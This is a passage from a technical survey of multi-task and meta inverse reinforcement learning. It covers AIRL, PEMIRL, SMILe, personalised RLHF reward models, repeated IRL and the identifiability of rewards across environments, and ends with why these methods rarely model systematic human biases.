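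Xu and colleagues tested ordinary pre-training by training one reward network on all the tasks, following the average gradient, and then fine-tuning it on each new task. This worked worse than starting from random parameters, while pre-training on a single task made little difference. They don't explain why pre-training on all the tasks hurt, but the cause is probably the same as for the flat line in the sine-wave example. Each sprite is the goal in about a third of its tasks and an obstacle in the rest. A single reward for all tasks must therefore give every sprite roughly the same value, so learning to tell sprites apart doesn't help the network.

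This is good evidence that the outer loss matters, since both networks learned from the same tasks. But the training data were cleaner than any record of human behaviour, because Xu and colleagues computed the optimal policy and the expected visits for each training task from its true reward, and their simulated demonstrators followed the maximum-entropy model. Their method also needs a finite set of states and known transition probabilities, because every gradient step requires solving a planning problem.

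### Learning a reward by adversarial training

Robots rarely come with a table of transition probabilities. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a version of maximum causal entropy IRL that only needs to try out actions in the environment or a simulator. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) trains a policy against a classifier, the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator and not from the policy:

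D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

The function f is a neural network, and π(a|s) is the policy's own probability of taking the action. The policy learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, with this reward:

log D(s,a) − log(1 − D(s,a)) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s)

Suppose the demonstrator takes the corridor at the lunchtime junction 71% of the time and the current policy takes it 50% of the time. The best classifier has exp f = 0.71 for the corridor and 0.29 for the café. The policy's reward is then 0.35 for the corridor and −0.54 for the café, so the policy shifts towards the corridor. When it also takes the corridor 71% of the time, both rewards are zero and the classifier does no better than chance.

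At that point f is just the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. It describes which way to turn in this building and would still favour the corridor if someone moved the library to the other side. Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two networks:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The terms in h can absorb changes that leave behaviour unchanged, like those made by Φ in the lunchtime example, and the observer keeps g as the reward. Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and the connections between states meet a technical condition. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still makes the learned reward depend only on the state for this purpose.

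AIRL did about as well as a leading imitation method in tests where the environment stayed the same, and much better when the environment changed. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* says AIRL also copes better with suboptimal demonstrations, but can take a lot of computation.

### The two-flag mountain car

Gleave and Habryka combined AIRL with Reptile, a cheaper relative of MAML that Nichol and colleagues had just introduced. Reptile picks a task, trains on it for N steps from the current starting point φ to reach θ_N, and then moves the starting point part of the way there:

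φ ← φ + ε(θ_N − φ)

With N = 1, this amounts to fitting one network to all the tasks. With more steps, the later gradients come from a network that has already begun to adapt to the task. Nichol and colleagues show that, when the steps are small, using these later gradients favours starting points where training on one batch of a task's data also reduces the error on another batch from the same task. Reptile therefore learns to generalise within a task without splitting the data into two sets or differentiating through the inner training.

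AIRL needs a policy as well as a reward for each task, so Gleave and Habryka tried two versions. One began every task with a random policy, and the other kept a separate policy for each task and resumed training it whenever that task came up. In both, Reptile set the starting point of the reward network only.

They tested these on a simulated car in a valley with a flag on each of the two peaks. Touching the goal flag gave a reward of 100, touching the decoy gave -100, and either one ended the episode. In the easier case, the goal was always on the left in one task and on the right in the other. Single-task AIRL solved this with very few trajectories, so meta-learning had almost nothing to improve.

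In the harder case, the goal changed sides at random between episodes, and the tasks differed in whether the red or the blue flag was the goal. Single-task AIRL could not reliably find a good solution even with 100 trajectories. The meta-learned versions failed too, because Reptile can learn a good starting point only if training on individual tasks makes progress.

The demonstrations contained enough information, because the learner could see where both flags were, and "go to the blue flag" would have explained every trajectory in the blue task. Gleave and Habryka blamed the failure on the best behaviour having two modes, driving left in some episodes and right in others. They conjectured that AIRL suffers from mode collapse, a common fault of adversarially trained image generators in which the generator learns to produce one kind of picture and neglects the rest.

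They also found that a fresh policy trained on a reward learned by AIRL usually failed, even if the policy that AIRL had trained alongside the reward did well. That is a serious fault in IRL, where the reward is supposed to be useful for finding new behaviour.

The experiment is more informative about AIRL than about meta-learning, because there was no room for improvement in one case and the underlying method did not work in the other. It also tested only an early prototype on a single toy problem.

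### Inferring a hidden task variable

In *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019) kept AIRL but dropped the learned starting point. Their method, PEMIRL, describes each task by a hidden variable m, a short list of numbers. In a navigation problem, m might represent the goal's position. An encoder network q(m|τ) infers m from one demonstration τ, and the reward f(s,a,m) and the policy π(a|s,m) both depend on m. To get the reward for a new task, the observer runs the encoder on one demonstration and puts the inferred m into f, without training the reward network further.

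PEMIRL's demonstrations do not need task labels, so it addresses the same problem as Choi and Kim's clustering, but m can vary continuously. If the goal could be anywhere on a plane, clustering would need a separate group for every goal position and would share nothing between neighbouring positions.

During training, the encoder infers m for a batch of demonstrations, the policy acts with those values, and a classifier compares the results with real demonstrations as in AIRL. However, the model could simply ignore m and learn an average reward for all the tasks. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues also maximise the mutual information between m and the trajectories:

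I(m;τ) = E[log p(m|τ) − log p(m)]

This measures how much information a trajectory gives about the task. With the library-lovers and storeroom-lovers at the landing, one trip gives about 0.47 bits of information on which type of person made it, where 1 bit would identify the type with certainty. If the reward did not depend on the type, the figure would be zero.

The exact probability p(m|τ) is too hard to compute, so Yu and colleagues use the encoder's estimate. The policy acts with a known m, and training adjusts the reward and the encoder to help the encoder recover that m from the resulting behaviour.

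A NeurIPS 2019 reviewer of the paper doubted that this term was necessary, because a classifier that used m would be harder to fool. In a maze test, though, removing the term lowered the average return from −14.1 to −39.2. How many numbers m contained mattered much less. The true task had three, but the return was −10.6 with one number, −14.1 with three and −15.4 with five.

### What PEMIRL achieved

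Yu and colleagues used four simulated control problems. A point had to get around a barrier to reach a goal, a four-legged "ant" had to walk forwards or backwards, one robot arm had to sweep an object to a target, and another had to push a mug. Each problem except the ant had 100 training tasks and 30 test tasks with new goals. The table gives the average return after one demonstration of the test task (higher is better).

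| | Point maze | Ant | Sweeping | Mug pushing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | −5.2 | 969 | −50.9 | −23.4 |
| Random actions | −51.4 | −56 | −259.7 | −106.9 |
| AIRL without a task variable | −18.2 | 128 | −152.8 | −51.6 |
| Meta-imitation | −6.7 | 219 | −89.0 | −28.1 |
| Meta-InfoGAIL | −7.7 | 872 | −87.1 | −27.6 |
| PEMIRL | −7.4 | 846 | −74.2 | −27.2 |

Meta-imitation and Meta-InfoGAIL also infer a task variable, but they use it to copy behaviour rather than to recover a reward. They did about as well as PEMIRL on most of the problems. The task variable was clearly useful, but the reward added little while the environment stayed the same.

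After the demonstration, Yu and colleagues changed the environment. They moved the maze's barrier to the other side, and disabled and shortened two of the ant's legs.

| | Maze with moved barrier | Ant with two disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy transferred without retraining | −28.6 | −27.9 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's reward | −29.1 | −76.2 |
| New policy trained on Meta-InfoGAIL's classifier | −29.7 | −38.7 |
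| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 152.6 |
| Expert | −5.4 | 331.2 |

The transferred policies kept heading for the side of the maze where the gap used to be. PEMIRL's own policy did no better (−28.9), so the improvement came from training a new policy on the inferred reward. One demonstration was enough to identify the goal, but training a policy to reach it still took 5.4 million simulated steps in the maze and 18 million for the ant, compared with 4 million and 15 million using the true reward.

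The maze result is stronger evidence of meta-learning than the ant result. The NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that the ant had only two tasks, so it did not have to generalise to a new one, and that the other test goals were probably close to ones seen in training. They also considered the competing methods poorly prepared for the changed environments. Only the goals varied during training, and an imitator also trained with the barrier in different positions might have done better.

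These tests also do not resolve the two-flag mountain-car problem. Each of Yu and colleagues' tasks had one fixed goal, so the task variable accounted for most of the variation in the best behaviour. In the mountain-car problem, the best direction changes from episode to episode within the same task.

### SMILe

*SMILe*, by Ghasemipour, Gu and Zemel, presented a closely related method at the same conference. It also uses an encoder to make AIRL's classifier and policy depend on demonstrations of the task. It trains the encoder together with the classifier, without a mutual-information term. To save computation, it reuses old practice runs instead of generating new ones after every update. It stores these runs by task, so unlike PEMIRL, it has to know which training demonstrations come from the same task.

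Ghasemipour and colleagues also had a different aim. They argue that maximum-entropy IRL is at its core about matching the states and actions that the demonstrator visits, not recovering the reward. Their experiments therefore measured behaviour and did not test whether the learned reward would work in a changed environment.

In one test, a simulated running robot had to match the speed shown in one to four demonstrations, with target speeds between 0.05 and 2.95. Given four demonstrations of each training task, SMILe's average error was 0.18. A meta-learned imitator that simply predicted the demonstrator's next action had an error of 0.93, and even 64 more detailed demonstrations per task only reduced this to 0.34. Such imitators make small mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states, where they make larger ones. SMILe's training penalises drifting away from the demonstrator's states, so its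 policy learns to avoid this. (An imitator that could ask the demonstrator for the right action in any state did better still, with an error of 0.08.)

In another test, the tasks differed in the physical properties of a walking robot's body. From a single demonstration, SMILe earned an average return of 3,107, compared with 1,290 for the simple imitator. The encoder had evidently encoded information about the robot's body as well as its goal. This helps with imitation but makes it harder to learn what the demonstrator values, because the encoder's output does not separate preferences from abilities.

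SMILe could also combine several demonstrations. An ant robot saw two points and had to walk to one of two places, depending on which point lay on the positive side of a boundary. It could learn the boundary only from earlier demonstrations. It chose correctly 68% of the time, while the simple imitator performed at chance. One NeurIPS 2019 reviewer summed up the method as "AIRL with conditioning", and another wanted comparisons with existing meta-IRL methods. Neither paper tested PEMIRL and SMILe against each other, so it is unclear which infers tasks better.

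### From 2023 to 2026

Later researchers have developed both ideas. Liu and Zhu, for example, combine a learned starting point with the penalty. *Acquiring and Adapting Priors for Novel Tasks via Neural Meta-Architectures* (2025) notes that MAML, which learns a starting point, is hard to scale to deeper networks and that its original experiments used only four layers. A later variant handles deeper networks by starting from one already trained on a large dataset.

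*Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) builds on the task variable of PEMIRL and SMILe, partly because that approach can learn from data collected in advance. Its task variable can affect the transition probabilities as well as the reward. The classifier in *Generalize and Guide* also takes a demonstration as input. Later work on rewards that depend on context, such as *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), still refers to MandRIL, PEMIRL and SMILe.

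### Language models and people who disagree

Hidden variables of this kind are also useful in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to produce responses with high predicted reward. The usual reward model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B))

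This is noisy rationality with two options and a rationality coefficient of 1. It also assumes that everyone has the same reward function r. If half the users prefer detailed answers and half prefer concise ones, the model will assign both the same reward, just as pooling did with the library-lover and the café-lover.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each user a hidden variable z and make the reward r(s,z) depend on it. An encoder reads a few of the user's comparisons and returns a probability distribution over z. Training maximises

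E_z[log P(user's choices | z)] − KL(q(z | user's comparisons) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well the model predicts the user's choices. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a prior, which limits how far a few answers can move the estimate of z.

PEMIRL's mutual-information term directly rewards the model for using z. This objective has no such term, and its second term penalizes using z, so the model will learn to use it only if ignoring it makes the predictions noticeably worse. With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues found that they had to repeat each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different sample of the same user's other answers, for the encoder to learn well.

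Poddar and colleagues tested the method, VPL, with reward models based on the language models GPT-2 and Llama 2. In the *Pets* dataset, two simulated users agreed on the best and worst of four animals but disagreed about the middle two. They built the other datasets from existing ratings of chatbot responses, with simulated users who each cared about a different quality, such as helpfulness or honesty. The table gives the percentage of choices that each reward model predicted correctly. The middle column is for a method that estimates how much rewards vary between users but cannot identify each user's reward.

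| Dataset and language model | One reward for everyone | Spread of rewards | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pets*, only disagreements (GPT-2) | 63.3 | 70.6 | 100 |
| *Pets*, all comparisons (GPT-2) | 94.9 | 95.0 | 100 |
| Chatbot responses, two users (GPT-2) | 49.8 | 49.6 | 74.8 |
| Chatbot responses, two users (Llama 2) | 47.2 | 49.5 | 76.4 |
| Chatbot responses, four users (GPT-2) | 53.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |

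The 95% in the second row is a good average score that hides a failure, because the users agree on most of those comparisons. The two-user results instead exaggerate the problem. Poddar and colleagues removed the responses on which the users agreed, so no single reward could have done much better than chance. VPL's advantage was smaller with four users, some of whom agreed on any given comparison.

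Policies trained on VPL's rewards also succeeded more often than those trained on a single reward in simulated robot problems, such as putting a bowl where a particular user wants it. The learner needed half as many questions to reach the same performance when it chose the most informative comparisons to ask about.

Comparisons show which option a user prefers but little about how large the rewards are, so the learned rewards can be far larger for one user than for another. Poddar and colleagues therefore replaced each reward with the average probability that the user would prefer that option to the others in the data. This puts every user's rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes training easier but compresses real differences in how strongly people feel.

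A continuous z allows for users who fall between types, unlike the fixed groups in *MiCRo*. Neither approach tries to explain why people's choices differ. Poddar and colleagues write that they are concerned less with irrationality than with people whose different preferences may all be rational, and that z could be combined with other models of how people choose. On its own, z can represent any consistent difference between two users' answers, including one caused by a mistake that only one of them makes.

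## What can several tasks reveal about a reward that one task cannot?

The methods described so far use other tasks mainly to save data. But some questions stay open however much data one task provides. Even a million trips through the lunchtime building would not show whether the person likes the library moderately, or likes it a lot but hates the walk.

Observing more people in the same building would not resolve the ambiguity either. If a hundred colleagues each have unknown tastes, each colleague's reward is ambiguous in the same way. A shared prior can make one explanation more plausible, but the colleagues' behaviour fits both explanations equally well. This is why Tran and colleagues needed their assumption about the average reward in each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this limit to continuous problems, where rewards in places the demonstrator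 never visits also remain undetermined.

Removing the ambiguity requires tasks that share an unknown reward but differ in something the observer knows, such as the layout of the building, the demonstrator's discount factor or a known part of the reward.

### Repeated inverse reinforcement learning

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split each task's reward into two parts:

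Y_t = θ∗ + R_t

The learner knows R_t, the goal of task t, but has to infer θ∗, which is what the person cares about in every task. For a self-driving car, R_t might reward parallel parking, while θ∗ covers courtesy to other drivers. A car that knew only R_t might block other cars in when it parks. Each state has its own reward, and θ∗ is between −1 and 1 in every state. One reference state has a reward of zero, since adding the same constant to every state's reward would not change which behaviour is best.

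If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ∗ quickly. Amin and colleagues use an environment where a person in any state can either stay there forever or move permanently to the reference state. An optimal person stays if θ∗(s) + R_t(s) is positive and leaves if it is negative. Suppose the person stays in the storeroom when R_t is zero. In the next task, the learner attaches a penalty of 0.5 to the storeroom. If the person now leaves, the storeroom is worth between 0 and 0.5, and the next penalty to try is 0.25.

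Each task halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once, so finding every reward to within ε takes O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations. Seven are enough for an accuracy of 0.01, regardless of the number of states. But each demonstration here shows what the person does in every state, so the number of observed choices per task grows with the number of states.

The other version of the problem lets nature choose the tasks, and nature may be an adversary:

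1. A task arrives, and the learner sees its environment and R_t.
2. The learner proposes a policy.
3. If the policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, the person counts a mistake and demonstrates the optimal behaviour. Otherwise there is no demonstration.

The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that contains all the values θ∗ might have, and acts optimally for the value at its centre. When it makes a mistake, it learns that the demonstrated policy beats its own under θ∗, although this was not so under the centre. That rules out half of the ellipsoid. The learner then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the other half, and the volume shrinks by a factor of at least e^(1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of unknown reward values. A small region around θ∗ always survives, so the shrinking has to stop. The number of mistakes M therefore satisfies

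M ≤ 2d(d+1) log(4√d/ε)

With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, this allows about 1,570 mistakes, no matter how many tasks arrive. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, d is the number of features rather than the number of states.

Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force a number of mistakes proportional to d log(1/ε). The adversary asks about one reward at a time and sets R_t so that the learner has an even chance of being wrong. The dependence on d is therefore unavoidable, though a gap remains between d in this lower bound and d² in the upper bound.

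A learner can make few mistakes without knowing the reward. If the same task arrives every day, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more about θ∗. The learner is guaranteed to have identified the reward only when no task could still make it err. Amin and colleagues prove that it must then know θ∗ to within ε.

These bounds assume that the person demonstrates complete behaviour. If the person demonstrates single trajectories instead, the bound grows by a factor proportional to 1/ε². The person also has to start the demonstration in the state where the learner went wrong, because a new trajectory from the beginning might never reach that state.

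Changing only the known part of the reward can also fail to reveal the unknown part. In the lunchtime building, the observer could offer any payment for visiting any room and would still not learn whether the person hates the corridor. Every trip to the library or the storeroom includes that walk, so a dislike of the corridor can be cancelled out by an extra liking for both rooms, and the observer has to change the building to tell whether the dislike exists. Amin and colleagues give the general rule that, in a fixed environment, the learner can never detect a change to θ∗ that adds the same amount to the value of every policy.

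### Changing the environment

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already studied an experimenter who could do this. They separate two sources of ambiguity about the reward of a perfectly rational agent. Doubling every reward, or adding a constant to all of them, only changes the units, so the agent behaves the same in every environment. They call this representational unidentifiability. Other rewards lead to the same behavior in one environment but different behavior in another. They call this experimental unidentifiability because a better experiment can remove it.

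Their example is a maze where the agent always takes a shortest path to a cell x. The path passes through another cell, y, which the agent may or may not value. Moving the walls shows that the agent does value y. In another maze, the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, so the observer can infer how the two rewards compare.

An experimenter who can set any transition probabilities needs only about log(d/ε) environments to infer the rewards of d states. The agent's choices between pairs of states identify the best and the worst. The experimenter then has the agent choose between each remaining state and a gamble that yields the worst state with probability α and the best with probability 1 − α. The α at which the agent switches shows where that state's reward lies between the worst and the best. One environment can test all the states at once.

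Real experimenters have fewer environments to choose from, so Amin and Singh also analyse a greedy rule. It picks the available environment expected to rule out the most rewards if the agent gives the least informative response. They tested the rule on 10×10 mazes with one cell worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best single-maze method they tried misestimated at least one cell's reward by more than 5. Greedy selection across several mazes was effective at identifying the rewards.

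### When do two environments fix the reward?

Noisy demonstrators make the mathematics simpler, because their choice probabilities carry more information than a single best action. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, start from the maximum-entropy policy and write every reward that could have produced it as

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

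Here λ is the amount of noise, the inverse of the rationality coefficient. The function v can be any function of the state, like Φ in the lunchtime example, so the policy leaves |S| numbers undetermined, one for each state.

Now suppose two demonstrators have the same reward but act in different environments or have different discount factors. Each provides an equation of this form, and the right-hand sides must be equal:

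λ log π₁ + v₁ − γ₁T₁v₁ = λ log π₂ + v₂ − γ₂T₂v₂

The unknowns are the values of v₁ and v₂ at each state, 2|S| in total, and each state-action pair gives one equation. Solutions can always differ by constant shifts in v₁ and v₂. If they can differ in no other way, the two demonstrators determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of problems value-distinguishing.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T₁,ₐ and I − γ₂T₂,ₐ side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the stacked matrix, the number of independent equations, is 2|S| − 1.

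Suppose someone spends each hour in either the café or the library, and decides at the end of the hour whether to stay or switch. Take η = 1 and compare these two rewards:

| Choice | Reward at once | Reward mostly delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the library | 1 | 1.1 |
| Switch to the café | 0 | 1 |
| Stay in the café | 0 | 0 |
| Switch to the library | 1 | 0.1 |

In the middle column, choosing the library gives a reward of 1 immediately. In the last column, it gives 0.1 immediately and another 1 an hour later, whatever the person does next. Someone with γ = 0.9 chooses the library 73% of the time in both cases, so we cannot tell from that person's choices alone which reward is right. A less patient person, with γ = 0.5, chooses it 73% of the time when the reward is immediate but 65% when most of it is delayed. The matrix for these two people has rank 3, which is exactly 2×2 − 1, so only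 one reward fits both, apart from constant shifts.

If the state also includes weather that is sunny or rainy and that nobody can influence, there are four states. The rank would have to be 7 to identify the reward, but it is at most 6. A person who gets an extra reward of 5 on every sunny day makes the same choices as someone indifferent to the sun, in any building and with any discount factor. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators can identify the reward when the state includes such an exogenous variable. They give stock prices and customer demand as examples, so this affects many practical problems.

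Predicting behaviour may not require the missing information. Rolland and colleagues show that demonstrations in two environments are enough to predict optimal behaviour in a third if watching a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. In a gridworld with wind, four demonstrators facing different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under other patterns, although the reward remained ambiguous. The unknown value of sunshine would matter if the person could move to a sunnier city, because the weather would then depend on their choice.

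Knowing the form of the reward can also help identify it. In a model of a firm's investment with 400 states, two environments gave a rank of 552, but identifying the reward required 799. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features (output, existing capital and new investment), the same two environments identified it exactly.

A single task with a deadline can sometimes provide the variation too. Suppose both rooms close at five and nothing after that affects the person. At the last decision, only the immediate reward counts, so the person chooses the library 73% of the time if the reward comes at once but 52% if it is mostly delayed. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can use a deadline to identify the reward up to a constant when the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows any final payoff, and the available actions lead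 to sufficiently varied visits to the states.

A pair of environments can make a reward identifiable with unlimited data but still require a huge amount in practice. If the second person's discount factor were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the delayed reward would predict 71% instead of 65%. Distinguishing 71% from 73% by two standard errors takes about 2,000 choices, compared with about 120 for distinguishing 65% from 73%. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated policies should cause only small errors in the reward. Well-chosen differences between tasks both remove ambiguity and reduce the number of demonstrations needed.

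### A common-sense reward

Glazer, Navon and colleagues (2024), in *Multi Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Common Sense Reward*, applied the split from repeated IRL to simulated robots. They assume that the designer can write down each task's goal, such as mopping a floor, but not the common sense that applies to every task, such as handling fragile objects carefully and not wasting electricity. They learn the common-sense part with adversarial IRL (AIRL). Each task's classifier adds the known goal R_t to the output of a network f that all the tasks share.

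Their experiments used Meta-World, a collection of tasks for a robot arm, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button. They invented two simple common-sense rewards that did not depend on the task. One favoured moving the hand at a speed of 0.8, and the other favoured actions with a total size of 3.

With a single task, the agent that AIRL trained alongside the reward learned to move as intended. But when Glazer and colleagues used the finished reward to train a new agent from scratch on the same task and target position, the new agent did not learn to do so. The correlation between the learned speed reward and the true one was only 0.18.

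This failure differs from the ambiguity that Cao and colleagues analyse. If the learned reward had differed from the true one only by a change like Φ, it would still have trained a new agent correctly in the same environment. The failure more likely occurs because AIRL updates the reward and the policy together, so the reward only has to correct the current policy's mistakes. Gleave and Habryka had seen the same failure in the mountain car task.

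Training on five target positions for the same task helped with new positions but not with new tasks. New agents reached 82–93% of the intended speed on the task used for training, and 20–50% on other tasks. In a separate test, an agent without a common-sense reward reached 40%, so the learned reward apparently had little effect outside its own task. The success with new positions probably came more from the variety of the data than the quantity, because the five targets supplied 50,000 trajectories, fewer than the 60,000 in the single-task experiment.

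Glazer and colleagues then trained the reward on six tasks with five targets each and tested it on a different task. The table gives the average hand speed and action size.

| | Hand speed | Action size |
|---|---|---|
| Expert trained on the true reward | 0.81 | 2.95 |
| Known goal only | 0.32 | 1.57 |
| Known goal plus learned common sense | 0.69 | 2.75 |
| Whole reward learned, with no known part | 0.11 | 1.30 |

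The correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88 for speed and 0.81 for action size. The method in the last row had the advantage of demonstrations from the test task, but it completed the task only about two-thirds of the time, while the others nearly always succeeded. Knowing the goals evidently mattered. The experiment was a favourable case, though, because both common-sense rewards were simple formulas and the learner knew every goal exactly.

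### Choosing what to vary

Researchers have recently studied which environments are worth using. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two gridworlds with the same features but different layouts. Teaching a learner in one gridworld can convey a reward that works in both, but teaching in the other, even with unlimited feedback, leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first.

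In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses which environment to watch the demonstrator in next. It first tries every available environment in turn, then picks the one where behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The worst loss across the available environments then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of trajectories. Having more environments lengthens the initial phase but does not slow this rate. In a new environment, however, parts of the reward that none of the available environments can reveal may cause a further error that more data cannot remove.

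The experiments show both benefits of several tasks. Each method was given 100 trajectories from a set of ten randomly generated environments, then tested on 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst loss, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" sets, every pair of environments differed by a similar amount, while in the "unevenly varied" sets some were near-duplicates and others were unusual.

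| Source of demonstrations | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When the ten environments varied evenly, using all of them mattered far more than their order. When they varied unevenly, the learner gained a lot by avoiding demonstrations in near-duplicate environments. When all ten revealed the same information about the reward, the methods performed about equally well.

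In a test with 100 mazes, actively choosing mazes worked as well with 20 trajectories as taking them in turn did with 100. The active method often picked mazes with no route to any goal. A demonstrator in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that all the reachable cells are worth the same.

Another option is to assume more about the reward instead of collecting demonstrations elsewhere. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for rewards that change over time, by looking for sparse or low-rank solutions among those that fit the demonstrations. The inferred reward is then only as reliable as the assumption, as with the normalisation that Tran and colleagues need.

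### The planner stays fixed

In all of this work, the observer already knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into behaviour. Amin, Jiang and Singh assume perfect optimality, as do Amin and Singh. Cao et al. and Rolland et al. assume maximum-entropy behaviour with a known discount factor and noise level. Glazer et al. trained their experts on the true reward.

In the two-room example, suppose the observer sees one person choose the library 73% of the time and another 65% of the time, and believes that their discount factors are 0.9 and 0.5 and that η = 1 for both. The rank condition holds, so the observer infers the mostly delayed reward, which is unique up to a constant. But if the second person is as patient as the first and only less reliable, with η = 0.6, the reward that comes at once predicts the same 65%. The observer would then have identified the wrong reward, and no further choices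 by these two people would reveal the error.

Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow the maximum-entropy model. Their results also hold for a wider family of randomised planners, but they leave open whether any of these describes real behaviour better. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses cases where the model of the demonstrator is misspecified, for example because the assumed noise level is wrong. Its guarantees then include an extra error proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is.

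In repeated IRL, a biased demonstration could cause a lasting error. Suppose the learner proposes a trip to the library, but the short-sighted library-lover objects and demonstrates a trip to the café. The ellipsoid algorithm treats the café trip as the better one, so it can cut away the person's true reward, and it has no step for restoring it.

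## Why have these methods mostly not been used to find systematic biases?

Most researchers who use several tasks to infer rewards take the demonstrator's planner as given, as Shah and colleagues pointed out in 2019. They cited four earlier papers that used several tasks, by Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, Choi and Kim, Gleave and Habryka, and Xu and colleagues, and added "though not for the purpose of inferring systematic biases".

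In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about a longer list of methods, which also included MandRIL's successors and the lifelong method ELIRL. They said all these methods infer rewards quickly from little data but do "not directly enable reward inference from suboptimal demonstrations".

Neither group explains why, so the reasons given here are inferences from the researchers' stated aims, their equations and their tests.

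| | Purpose | What the tasks share | What varies | Assumed planner | Test demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf | Learn from several teachers; find what motivates experimental subjects | A prior learned from all tasks | Reward and reliability | Boltzmann, or any policy that loses little value | Simulated, mostly Boltzmann |
| Babeş-Vroman and colleagues | Recognise people's intentions | One reward per cluster | Reward | Boltzmann, coefficient 0.5 | Simulated paths; one person driving in four prescribed styles |
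| Choi and Kim | Group behaviour by reward | One reward per cluster | Reward | Boltzmann, one coefficient for everybody | Simulated agents; four styles of play in *Mario Bros.* |
| Gleave and Habryka | Need fewer demonstrations | Mean reward weights | Reward | Maximum causal entropy | Simulated with the same planner; a trained car controller |
| Xu and colleagues | Learn new rewards from a few demonstrations | Starting point of the reward network | Reward | Maximum entropy | Simulated with the same planner |
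| Glazer and colleagues | Learn a reusable reward | Common-sense reward | Known goal | Maximum causal entropy | Agents trained on the true reward |

Some of these planners differ in where the noise enters. In Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' model, for instance, the demonstrator expects to make random choices later and allows for this when choosing now. But none of the methods in the table estimates an error with a consistent direction.

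### The aims did not require it

Most of this work was meant to reduce the amount of data needed. Gleave and Habryka call sample efficiency a key design goal because human demonstrations are costly to collect. Xu and colleagues give the example of a door-opening robot, for which demonstrating every type of doorknob could be prohibitively expensive.

Other researchers wanted to tell goals apart. Besides surveillance, Babeş-Vroman and colleagues suggest an automatic door that recognises who intends to walk through it and a heating system that adjusts based on where the homeowner is probably driving. Biases matter little for some of these uses, because someone who always underestimates how long the walk will take still intends to go through the door.

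*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts two reasons that *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave for inferring rewards: to model how humans and animals learn, and to build agents that perform well in a particular domain. Systematic errors are central to modeling learning, but most multi-task researchers were trying to build agents. For that purpose, the errors are a nuisance that a designer can often avoid by choosing competent demonstrators.

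Some theoretical work supports ignoring biases when the demonstrator is competent. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the right optimal policies, given unlimited data, only if the demonstrator takes optimal actions most often. A skilled robot operator may well meet this condition, but the short-sighted library-lover, who goes to the café every day, does not. But Schwarzer and colleagues also cite Hong and colleagues, who showed that when actions are continuous, a tiny error in the model of the demonstrator can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

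Researchers who did care about biases mostly chose a particular kind of error in advance and designed a method for it. Shah and colleagues note that by 2019 there were IRL methods for demonstrators who are short-sighted, sensitive to risk, or mistaken about how their environment works. Multi-task researchers had meanwhile made the opposite simplification, keeping the planner fixed so that they could study how rewards vary.

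The aims may be changing as more AI systems work alongside people. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) cites evidence that agents trained without accounting for human biases do badly with human partners, especially on cooperative tasks. A robot that copies an expert and then works alone doesn't have this problem.

### What noisy rationality does with a repeated mistake

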